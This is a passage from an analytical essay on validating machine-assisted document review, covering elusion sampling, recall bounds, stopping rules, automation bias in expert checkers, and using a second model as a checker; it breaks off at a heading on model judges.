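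Researchers sometimes correct a reference standard by rechecking the documents where a model's label differs from it. In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, two trained reviewers re-examined a label from a Cochrane review whenever all ten runs of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted it. They changed five labels from include to exclude, which left 93 included records. The corrections are probably sound, but rechecking only the disagreements can only raise the models' scores, because documents that both the models and the original reviewers wrongly excluded are never rechecked. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar problem with a way to compare software and manual review without letting the validation sample predetermine the result.

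### Why validation needs experts

An error rate is a comparison between the machine's labels and labels from another source. When relevance depends on expert judgement, such as whether an email bears on a legal claim, that source has to be an expert. If a team removes every expert, the machine may still work well, but nobody will be able to tell. This is probably the best argument against full automation, because it holds even if the machine is more accurate than the people it replaced. Experts can meet this need by auditing a sample, without reading every document.

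Statisticians have looked for ways to evaluate language models with fewer human labels, but their methods still need some. In Kim's *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), a model rates every item and people rate a subsample, with more human ratings where the model's are less reliable. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a model judge's error rates on a small human-labelled set, then corrects for them in the larger test. Agreement among models can't replace human labels because, as *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) notes, models can agree closely with each other and much less with people.

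Labels can come from later events or finished reviews, as well as from an expert working on the current review. The ignition-switch recall, for example, revealed that the 2003 complaint about the Saturn Ion had been missed. Finished reviews contain thousands of decisions that experts have already made and argued over. Aigner and colleagues took five of their six test collections from SYNERGY, an open repository of such decisions, so they could score a model without asking anyone to screen the abstracts again.

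Outcomes are an especially poor source of labels for misses, because a wrongly rejected document is usually discovered only if something else leads back to it, sometimes years later. Outcomes work better when the truth about every document emerges regardless of what the machine decided, as with referral letters for patients who will all eventually receive a diagnosis.

Archives have a different weakness. They record decisions about other collections, made under other criteria. A model may also already know the subject. Cormack and Grossman warn that heavy press coverage of the opioid litigation may limit what the Redgrave results imply for less publicised cases. The objection is most convincing when the archive comes from the same stream of documents, reviewed under the same criteria. Aigner and colleagues' sixth collection, on pancreatic surgery, came from a living review, whose past decisions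 could fairly test a model for the next update. Even there, experts made those decisions, and someone has to keep adding new ones if the literature changes.

### Sampling the discard pile

If the labels are good enough, the team can look for misses with an elusion test, the method lawyers usually use. After finishing the review and finalizing the discard pile, the team draws a random sample from the pile for an expert to read. The sample should preferably be mixed with some accepted documents so that the expert can't tell which ones the machine rejected. Elusion is the fraction of the discard sample that is relevant. Multiplying it by the size of the pile gives the estimated number of misses, which the team can use to estimate recall.

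According to ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, elusion tests have become popular partly because relevant documents are often too rare for a sample of the whole collection to measure recall well. In the Redgrave comparison, where about 7% of documents were relevant, the expert labelled 1,000 random documents and found 73 relevant ones, but the 95% confidence interval for the tool's recall still ran from 78% to 94%. At 1% prevalence, a random sample of the same size would contain about ten relevant documents.

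Elusion tests have a sampling problem too. In the running example, the machine marks 950 of the 1,000 relevant documents, so its true recall is 95%, and it leaves the other 50 in a discard pile of 94,100. If the expert reads 1,500 documents from the pile, there is about a 45% chance that none will be relevant, which would put estimated recall at 100%. Finding one relevant document lowers the estimate to 94%, and finding two lowers it to 88%.

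A team with a clean sample should therefore ask how many misses could still be there. Suppose a share p of the pile is relevant. Each random draw has a chance of 1 − p of being irrelevant, so the chance that all k draws are irrelevant is (1 − p)^k. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^k = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives k × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/k. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If k random checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/k.

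For 1,500 checks, the bound is 3/1,500, or 0.2%, which is 188 documents in a pile of 94,100. With 188 misses, recall would be 950/1,138, or about 83%, and the team can't claim more than that with 95% confidence. The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes. It treats the 950 as known because analysts read everything the machine marks relevant.

| Random checks | Chance of a clean sample, given 50 misses | Misses a clean sample still allows | Recall certified by a clean sample |
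|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 77% | 565 | 63% |
| 1,500 | 45% | 188 | 83% |
| 2,670 | 24% | 106 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 7% | 56 | 94% |

Certifying 90% recall takes about 2,670 checks with no misses, or 38 to 67 hours at the reading speed McQuillen and McCann give. Even if the machine's true recall is 95%, a sample of that size would contain no misses only about one time in four. If the expert finds one miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/k, and certifying 90% recall would take about 4,230 checks.

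It takes far fewer labels to show that a machine is bad than to show that it is good. Wang and colleagues used a sample of 150 records to rule out letting either of two Llama models exclude studies on its own.

Lawyers often choose the sample size by a different rule, which can mislead. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in e-discovery on samples of 2,399 documents, the number that gives a margin of error of 2% at 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that people who quote that margin are only stating a sample size. The 2% applies when the share being estimated is near one half. In the example, 2% of the discard pile would be 1,882 documents, almost twice the number of relevant documents in the whole collection. If a sample of 2,399 contains no relevant documents, it supports a much tighter bound, about 0.125%,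 but an opponent who hears only "2%" can't tell what recall it implies. The opponent may not get the recall figure either, since the court in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* refused to order disclosure of such metrics.

Overall agreement is an even weaker test. In the review protocol *Causes of mortality in humanitarian crises requiring coordinated response*, two people label batches of 300 abstracts, and the model must agree with them on at least 98%. That permits up to six disagreements per batch. If 3% of the abstracts were relevant, the model could miss six of the nine relevant ones in a batch and still pass.

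The expert's own mistakes can also distort an elusion test. If an expert wrongly marks 1% of irrelevant documents as relevant, a sample of 1,500 will contain about 15 false misses and, on average, less than one real one. Counting them all as real would put recall near 50%. Rechecking those 15 documents takes little time and removes most of the problem, but it doesn't catch relevant documents that the expert marked as irrelevant. If the expert recognises only 85% of relevant documents, a sample of 1,500 in which they find no misses could still leave up to about 221 misses overall, instead of 188.

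An elusion test also covers only the documents that no one read. ACEDS warns that a team relying on it alone can overestimate recall, and advises also sampling the documents that reviewers coded as relevant and those they coded as irrelevant. In the earlier example, the machine missed 50 relevant documents and the lawyers recognised only 808 of the 950 they read, so true recall was 81%. A perfectly accurate elusion test would find the machine's 50 misses but not the lawyers' 142, giving a recall estimate of 94%.

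### Deciding when to stop

In continuous active learning, the discard pile doesn't exist until reviewers stop reading. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) distinguishes heuristic stopping rules from rules that certify a level of recall. Heuristic rules rely on patterns that most reviews share, such as a falling rate of relevant documents in each new batch. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* describes one that tells reviewers to stop after reading 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every relevant document found. These rules take little effort to apply, but they don't guarantee a level of recall for an unusual collection.

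Lewis and colleagues prove that the obvious way to certify recall falls short of its target on average. The method is to label a random sample in advance and stop as soon as reviewers have found, say, 80% of its relevant documents. In their simplest example, every document is relevant, the target is 50% and the sample has ten documents. Reviewers stop when they reach the fifth, and average recall is then about 45%. This happens because reviewers check the estimate after every batch and stop the first time it meets the target, which is more likely when the estimate is too high.

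Elusion tests have the same bias if a team repeats them until one finds no misses. With 188 misses in the discard pile, a sample of 1,500 passes about 5% of the time. If the team draws five fresh samples and retraining between them improves nothing, the chance of at least one pass is about 23%. The humanitarian protocol has a similar weakness, because its team refines the prompt on successive batches until one reaches 98%. Refinement may well improve the model, but the batch that finally passes gives an inflated estimate of the improvement. A further batch, with no changes allowed afterwards, would be a fairer test.

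Lewis and colleagues avoid the bias by fixing the stopping point before the review begins. For 80% recall with 95% confidence, a team can take a random sample of 14 relevant documents and read until it has found all 14. If it had reached only 80% recall, the chance of finding them all would be 0.8^14, or about 4%. With a sample of 50, the team needs to find 45, and with a sample of 158, it needs to find 135.

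A small sample often makes the review longer. If one of 14 sample documents is oddly worded, it may sit near the bottom of the ranking, and reviewers have to read almost everything to reach it. A single wrong label can have the same effect. In tests on news articles, the worst-case review effort for one topic was 14 times higher with 14 sample documents than with 30. For rare topics, however, a smaller sample may be better, because at 1% prevalence, finding 30 relevant documents by random sampling means reading about 3,000.

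### How much a miss matters

All these rules count misses equally, whatever their importance, and sampling can't easily correct for this. A clean sample of 1,500 allows up to 188 misses, and statistically, all of them could be critical. If the sample does contain misses, the expert can at least check how new and important they are.

Some low-recall reviews still reach the right conclusion. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, studied reviews of diagnostic tests, which often have to decide whether a test is accurate enough to use. Their rule stops the reading when the estimate of the test's accuracy is at least one margin of error away from a chosen threshold. Across 135 outcomes, decisions about false positive rates matched those based on all the evidence in 97% of cases, at an average recall of 31%, and decisions about sensitivity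 matched in 93% of cases, at an average recall of 42%. For sensitivity, the rule did better than stopping at about 75% recall, which matched in 89% of cases, because reading continued when the evidence was close to the threshold. These results apply to yes-or-no decisions based on pooled numbers, so they don't justify stopping at 42% recall in litigation, where a party must hand over the relevant documents.

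In *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, a second paper from 2026, Fletcher and Stevenson compare the value of reading on with its cost. The reviewer continues only while

ρ × EVPI > c

where ρ is the chance that the next document bears on the decision, c is the cost of reading it, and EVPI, the expected value of perfect information, is how much better the decision would be on average if the reviewer knew the truth. Suppose a patent adviser thinks there is a 10% chance that some earlier publication invalidates an application, and that missing it would leave the client £200,000 worse off than finding it. If the adviser would otherwise file, perfect information is worth £20,000. At £5 a document, the adviser should read on while the next one has more than a 1 in 4,000 chance of being that publication. Once it turns up, the search can end, because more examples would not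 change the advice. In a systematic review, by contrast, each study shifts the estimate a little.

Analysts may have no good estimate of what a missed hazard report would cost, and the error rate at which removing the analysts would break even depends on that cost.

Medical evidence suggests that the damage from human misses is uneven. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* found that in three of seven screenings by a single person, the missed studies would have substantially changed the result of the meta-analysis, which statistically pools the studies. All three seem to come from one evaluation, because *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* reports three changes in six screenings for that evaluation and none in the only other evaluation that checked. In one of the seven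 screenings, an inexperienced reviewer missed 11 of 19 studies.

### When an old sample no longer applies

Finding no relevant documents in a sample of the discarded set supports a claim about that set. Cormack and Grossman's *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review* distinguishes a review method's quality from its reliability, meaning how consistently it gives an acceptable result. A single elusion test, which checks such a sample, measures quality but provides little evidence of reliability.

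New kinds of document are the simplest problem. If chat messages make up 1% of a discard pile, a sample of 1,500 contains about 15 of them. Finding no misses among those 15 is still consistent with an error rate of nearly 20%, so if chat messages then become half the collection, the old result is almost useless. Miss rates can differ even between similar tasks. In Looareesuwan and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 missed none of the 44 eligible studies in one review and three of 30 in the next. By the rule of three, finding no misses among 44 only rules out a miss rate above about 7%.

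Changing the criteria can do more damage than changing the documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash performed reasonably well when Mäntylä and colleagues used it to find papers on AI in software testing. But when they asked the narrower question of whether each study had taken place in the software industry, the model accepted almost any mention of industrial relevance. Under the team's usual rule of including a paper if either of two models accepted it, the models would have passed 228 of 445 papers, compared with 33 for the human judge. Agreement would have been 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team noticed the problem because someone had labelled the papers, and it raised agreement to 0.77 by adding a third model and requiring all three to accept a paper.

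A supplier can also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and a team may reword its own prompt. Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, found that four models' labels were highly sensitive to prompt changes, although their task was rating search-engine suggestions. Rerunning a fixed set of expert-labelled documents after every change will catch large failures with little effort, but it can't detect errors on kinds of document missing from the set.

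Some people who know that a machine sorts their documents may also choose their words to attract attention or avoid it. Tavakoli and Zamani list inputs written to mislead a model among the known weaknesses of machine labelling. A sample taken before people began doing this contains no such documents. The resulting misses are concentrated in documents that somebody wanted the machine to miss, and there may be too few of these for a random sample to find.

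Fresh samples deal with most of these changes, but they require more expert reading in a continuous stream than in a single large review. The number of checks depends mainly on the error rate the team wants to rule out, and hardly at all on the size of the pile. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 reports a month, with the same prevalence and machine accuracy as in the running example. To certify 90% recall each month, its experts would have to read about a quarter of the discard pile without finding a miss.

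## Whether experts catch the machine's errors

An expert can estimate how often a machine is wrong by reading a random sample of its decisions, but this leaves nearly all of the mistakes uncorrected. An analyst could instead check every decision before it takes effect, which makes review safer only if the analyst notices most of the wrong labels and leaves the right ones alone. In experiments where people see the machine's answer first, they often do neither well enough to beat the machine alone.

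### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt them. An analyst makes a commission error by confirming a "privileged" label on an ordinary business email, and an omission error by skimming past a hazard report because the software did not flag it.

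People can also trust a machine too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a review of research on how people use automated aids, notes that false alarms often cause this. In the running example, about five in six of the documents the machine marks relevant are false alarms, so an analyst could easily start to discount its flags. A checker can fail by letting errors through or by overruling correct decisions, so a fair test has to count both kinds of failure.

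### People and machines together

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores measured in standard deviations.

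| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
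| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People performed better on average with AI help than without it, but the more accurate of the two, person or AI, would usually have done better alone. Document review consists mostly of decisions between fixed options, and on such decisions people and AI together did worse on average than the more accurate of the two alone.

One set of experiments in the collection used the same design for several tasks. The AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, while people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate when they saw the AI's answers. The AI was also 73% accurate at identifying birds, but people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. Their data fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

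Whether checking helps therefore seems to depend heavily on who does it. In the accuracy studies covered earlier, software often matched or beat contract lawyers and graduate researchers, so having them confirm its decisions could well lower accuracy. Nobody has compared software with the veteran analysts at the Aviation Safety Reporting System, who may still be more accurate.

The average loss obscures real differences between experiments, which account for almost all the variation in results (97.7%). There is no overall loss when the studies from 2022 and 2023 are analyzed alone. Most of the outcomes were general measures of performance, such as accuracy, but a lawyer who fears missing a document might accept a human-machine combination that makes more errors overall if it finds more of the relevant documents.

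### Checking text

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, came closer to document checking by asking people to judge written answers outside their expertise. Confirmation bias is the habit of favouring information that supports what one already believes. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first, questioned an OpenAI model from 2023, and then answered again. They knew the model was right most of the time, and its original answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

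The participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers. Those answers were wrong in 192 cases, and participants got 72 of these right. The model's original answers were right in the other 576 cases, but the overall score implies that participants got roughly 100 of these wrong, so they introduced more errors than they corrected. The figure of 72 also overstates how well they caught errors, because in 20 of those cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by asking it several questions.

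The participants spent about seven minutes on each question, so haste probably doesn't explain why they missed errors. Research didn't necessarily help either. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in a model's long answers after checking them online, even when the answers were wrong.

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, because people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia's team reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They may have had harder questions, but the pattern also fits people simply answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. If so, the benefit of working together came from people knowing things the model didn't, and it would shrink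 as models learn more.

*Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts parts of a systematic review and stops at set points until a researcher approves its work. After a short trial, 22 of 63 students, researchers and industry professionals said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. They may act differently when their name is on a review, but requiring approval does not ensure that anyone checks the work.

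Experts can also make too little use of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for physicians who had only conventional resources and 92% for GPT-4 by itself. The trial did not establish why physicians using GPT-4 scored so far below the model alone. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

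Planted errors measure checking more directly, because the experimenter knows exactly what the checker should find. They can also show whether people overlook missing information more often than wrong information, which matters when an analyst reads a machine's summary instead of the document. The evidence on this conflicts. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, concludes from simulations that missing facts may be especially hard to spot. But physicians in a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). Models that act as checkers have much more trouble with omissions.

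Human checking can work very well on some text. According to *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A person who has the recording, or remembers the conversation, can check the note against it. An analyst who sees only a label and the software's reason for it has nothing independent to check them against until they read the document.

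People may also defer to software less at work than in experiments. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the replies that software drafted to patients' messages. They did not accept the drafts blindly, but the low rate is weak evidence of careful checking, because the software drafted a reply to every message, including many that needed none.

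### What expertise adds

Recchia's participants knew little about their subjects. The best-known test of how much expertise helps a checker catch a machine's errors comes from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a rating for each image, but the experimenters had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

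The table sets their results beside Recchia's. The last column is a calculation from the others, weighted by how often the advice was right.

| Checkers | Advice right | Right when the advice was wrong | Wrong when the advice was right | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people with a language model | 75% | 38% | 18% | 71% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 70% | 20% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 70% | 25% | 19% | 64% |
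| Very experienced radiologists | 70% | 46% | 18% | 71% |

More experienced radiologists overcame wrong suggestions more than twice as often as less experienced ones, but were wrong about as often when the suggestion was right. Only the most experienced group did at least as well as the suggestions alone, and even they were wrong on more than half of the images where the suggestion was wrong.

These figures exaggerate the damage that bad advice does. Dratsch and colleagues compared performance on images with right and wrong suggestions, so part of the gap comes from the help the right suggestions gave. The images with wrong suggestions may also have been harder. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals did significantly worse with incorrect AI advice than with none, and much better with correct advice.

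*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study that measured omission errors. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. A trade-press report, AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, adds that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when they had the prompts. The study was small and contained unusually many AI errors.

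If analysts confirming the running example's 94,100 rejections had the same sensitivities, they would recover about 20 of the 50 relevant documents among them instead of 35. At the reading speed McQuillen and McCann give, the work would take about 1,350 to 2,350 hours, or roughly 70 to 120 hours for each document recovered. The analysts could recover even fewer in practice, because only one rejection in 1,882 is wrong and an analyst might confirm thousands of correct ones before reaching a mistake.

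Experts trained in the weaknesses of AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which Sánchez also reviews, reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with serious errors in three of six written cases reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. Because all of the physicians had taken the course, the trial cannot show how much it helped.

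In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. The use of a machine may therefore not be the main problem, and a partner who checks a junior lawyer's coding could be misled in much the same way.

### From images to documents

Bad advice probably misleads experts who review text as well as those who review images, because it also misled the physicians who read written cases. Expertise may protect against this in text too. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiologists in training on written descriptions of breast cases instead of images. Training level had a strong protective effect, with an odds ratio of 0.09 (about one-eleventh the odds), but the size of that effect is very uncertain because the study had only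 20 trainees.

The exact percentages shouldn't carry over to other tasks, because they depend on how hard the machine's answer is to check. Assisted experts do best on tasks where checking is easy. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The AI directs the radiologist to a particular spot to look at. Sánchez suggests that this ease of checking may explain why AI helps in screening but did not help physicians reason through whole cases, where checking a diagnosis takes about as much work as making one. MASAI shows that AI can improve expert reading, but it had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the experts improved on the AI.

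In document review, some of the machine's answers are easier to check than others. If a tool marks an email relevant and quotes the sentence that makes it so, an analyst can check the claim in seconds. If the tool rejects the email, there is no quoted sentence to check, and the analyst has to read the whole email to be sure that nothing in it matters. Misses therefore take longer to check for than false alarms, and they are usually the errors that people keep an expert to prevent.

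*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations of a machine's answer can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A quoted passage may well help an analyst reject a false alarm, but a fluent paragraph on why a document is irrelevant gives the analyst less to check and may discourage further reading.

### The experts or the way of working

Defenders of expert review can fairly object that most of these experiments tested the same arrangement. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. They showed a small gain on average, but the confidence interval ran from a sizeable loss to a large gain.

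People in these experiments also had little chance to learn when the machine was unreliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, recoded all 74 papers from the same meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants were right. Ten of the papers included conditions with feedback.

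| Conditions | g without feedback | g with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Only those with AI explanations | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Here too, g compares the human-AI combination with the better of the human or the AI alone. The difference between studies with and without feedback is largest where the AI explained its answers, perhaps because people learn from feedback which explanations to believe. But the +0.30 comes from only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

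Document review is a poor setting for this kind of learning because an analyst who wrongly confirms a rejection seldom finds out, and may do so only years later, as happened with the ignition-switch complaint. An organisation would have to create the feedback itself, for example by having a second expert rule on a sample of each day's decisions and showing the analyst the results.

The objection is a good reply to the claim that experts have nothing to contribute. It is a weaker defense of the usual human-in-the-loop proposal, in which a person approves what the machine has already decided, because the discouraging results come from that arrangement. Anyone who wants to keep an expert for safety needs to specify a different arrangement.

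### Reading before seeing the answer

The best-supported change is to have analysts decide before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think about a case before they can accept a recommendation. It reports that they reduce over-reliance. Islam and colleagues cite the same line of research, by Buçinca and others, as a guide for designing checkpoints.

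Committing to an answer first doesn't by itself prevent automation bias. All of Recchia's participants did so, and the probability they gave to the model's answer still rose from 53% to 81% after they talked to it. Their first guesses were barely better than chance, so they had little reason to defend them. Someone who knows the subject has more to go on. Redgrave's expert, who had coded documents blind, stood by most of his rejections even after seeing the tool's reasons for disagreeing. That isn't automation bias, though it could be either sound judgement or stubbornness.

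An analyst has to read a document to confirm its rejection properly, just as in blind reading. Seeing the proposed label first therefore saves time mainly when the analyst reads less carefully, which makes errors harder to catch. If an organisation's analysts don't have time to read every document blind, they probably don't have time to confirm every decision properly either, and it may be better for them to read only some documents blind.

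Recall also depends on how the two judgements are combined. Suppose an expert who recognises 85% of relevant documents reads the whole collection blind. If a document stays in when either the expert or the machine accepts it, the expert would recover about 43 of the machine's 50 misses, and recall would exceed 99%. If both had to accept it, the expert could only remove documents, and recall would drop to the 81% calculated earlier. The first result optimistically assumes that the expert and the machine make unrelated mistakes. Their mistakes do partly differ, since the commercial screening platform described earlier made most of its errors on abstracts that the human reviewers had agreed about.

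Someone still has to settle disagreements. If the analyst does this after seeing the machine's reasons, they can again feel pressure to defer to it. Using a third reader who doesn't know which label came from the machine would avoid that, but would take more expert time.

Blind reading may also keep analysts in practice. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who look for adenomas, a type of growth in the bowel. In procedures done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced AI support, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Changes in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, analysts who spend their days approving labels could become worse at the reading that justifies their role.

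### Planted errors and limits on pace

An organisation can plant known errors in an analyst's queue to see how many the analyst catches. If it plants 50 relevant documents labelled "not relevant" and the analyst catches 30, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The planted documents should be real misses, such as those found in earlier samples of the discard pile, because invented ones may be too easy to catch. Someone also has to keep the false labels out of the final result.

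Planting errors is a good way to measure checking, but the evidence that it improves checking is only indirect. Dratsch's study and the trial of AI-trained physicians both used planted errors to measure participants' performance, and neither tested whether people who expect planted errors become more careful. They might, because planted errors make mistakes less rare and, if the analyst learns the answer straight away, supply the feedback that Berger and colleagues think is missing. But planted errors might equally teach analysts to recognise the tests.

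The evidence for limiting pace is also indirect. Recchia and colleagues cite a review that found heavier mental load worsens automation bias, and Sánchez notes that vigilance falls with fatigue and large caseloads. The simplest reason for a limit is that people can't check what they have no time to read. A plan that gives analysts 130 hours to confirm 94,100 rejections allows about five seconds for each.

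More time does not guarantee better checking, as Recchia's study showed at seven minutes per question. Fast review is not always careless, either. The Waterloo team in the 2009 search comparison did well at about three seconds a document, though its members already knew the collection. A sensible workload limit would have to vary with the length of the document and the analyst's familiarity with the material, and would mainly rule out workloads that make a real check impossible.

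Other remedies have less evidence to support them. In a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggests showing how likely each AI output is to be right, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable. The experiment did not test these proposals. Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. Recchia's team told half of its participants that they could earn a £6 bonus if their way of questioning the model proved useful, and found no significant effect on accuracy.

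Some participants also read arguments for both possible answers before they questioned the model. They were more often right when the model's original answer was wrong, but the arguments had no significant benefit overall, and these participants' stated confidence matched their results less well. Reading an argument for each side might still be worthwhile for borderline documents, where a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

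### When a check is worth adding

A check does two things to accuracy, and a short calculation shows which is larger. Let e be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the checker corrects, and s the share of correct decisions that the checker spoils. The check raises accuracy only if

e × c > (1 − e) × s

The very experienced radiologists corrected about 46% of the system's errors and spoiled about 18% of its correct answers. At those rates, they would improve a system that was wrong more than about 28% of the time and make a more accurate one worse. If the system were 95% accurate, they would correct 2 or 3 errors in every 100 cases and spoil about 17 correct answers. As people came to trust a better system, they would probably spoil a smaller share of its correct answers, but they would probably also correct a smaller share of its errors. The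 calculation fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people improve weak systems and make strong ones worse. It also suggests that human checking that helped with an older model may reduce accuracy with a better one.

Accuracy counts all errors equally, which document review usually shouldn't. If M is the cost of an error left in place and F the cost of a correct decision spoiled, the check is worthwhile, before paying for the expert's time, when

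e × c × M > (1 − e) × s × F

If the analysts who check the discard pile recover 20 relevant documents but also wrongly bring back 1% of the irrelevant ones, they add about 940 false alarms. Accuracy falls, but the check is still worthwhile if missing one relevant document is worse than about 47 false alarms plus a twentieth of the reading time. That could easily be true of a letter that decides a lawsuit or a report of a dangerous fault, but not of a fifth copy of an email that both sides already have.

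An expert who checks only the documents the machine accepts can't recover any it missed, so adding this check can make the review less safe when misses are the main danger. The check is much easier to justify when the main danger is releasing something that should be withheld, such as a privileged letter.

An analyst who agrees with everything corrects none of the machine's errors and overturns none of its correct decisions, so the organisation pays for a review that changes nothing. The harm comes if the organisation skips a sample audit because it believes that someone has already checked the decisions.

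Organisations can test which of these cases they are in by estimating c and s. They can estimate c by planting errors. To estimate s, they can have other experts label a sample of documents blind, then count how often the analyst overturns a machine decision that those experts consider correct. The analysts most likely to do well on both measures know something the machine doesn't, such as the history of a client or of a faulty part, and can apply that knowledge to the document before they see the machine's label.

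## Whether a second model can replace the expert checker

Experts who confirm a machine's labels often overlook its errors, and confirming a large discard pile takes them hundreds of hours. A second model could check every document instead, cheaply and without fatigue. Researchers call a model that evaluates another model's output a judge. An organisation that used one could stop paying analysts to check individual documents.

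A second model can replace the expert checker only if it detects the first model's errors, its own errors are independent of the first model's, and its reliability is known. Researchers have tested detection in some detail but have much less evidence on whether two models make different mistakes.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of two models misses 5% of the relevant documents, and a document is kept if either model accepts it. If their misses are independent, both models miss only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the relevant documents. In the running example, the first model discards 50 of the 1,000 relevant documents, and the second would recover all but two or three. If both models miss the same documents, the second recovers none of the 50 and the miss rate stays at 5%.

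Most real pairs of models probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If p is each model's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses, then

joint miss rate = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both models | Relevant documents lost, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 2 or 3 |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 12 |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 31 |
| 1 | 5% | 50 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 leaves almost five times as many misses as independence would.

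The second model also adds false alarms. If each model wrongly accepts 5% of the irrelevant documents, and these errors are also independent, false alarms rise from 4,950 to about 9,650. Analysts then have to read the extra documents, or the organisation has to tolerate a precision of about 9%. Keeping a document only when both models accept it would cut false alarms to about 250, but recall would fall to about 90%.

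### Model judges and omissions

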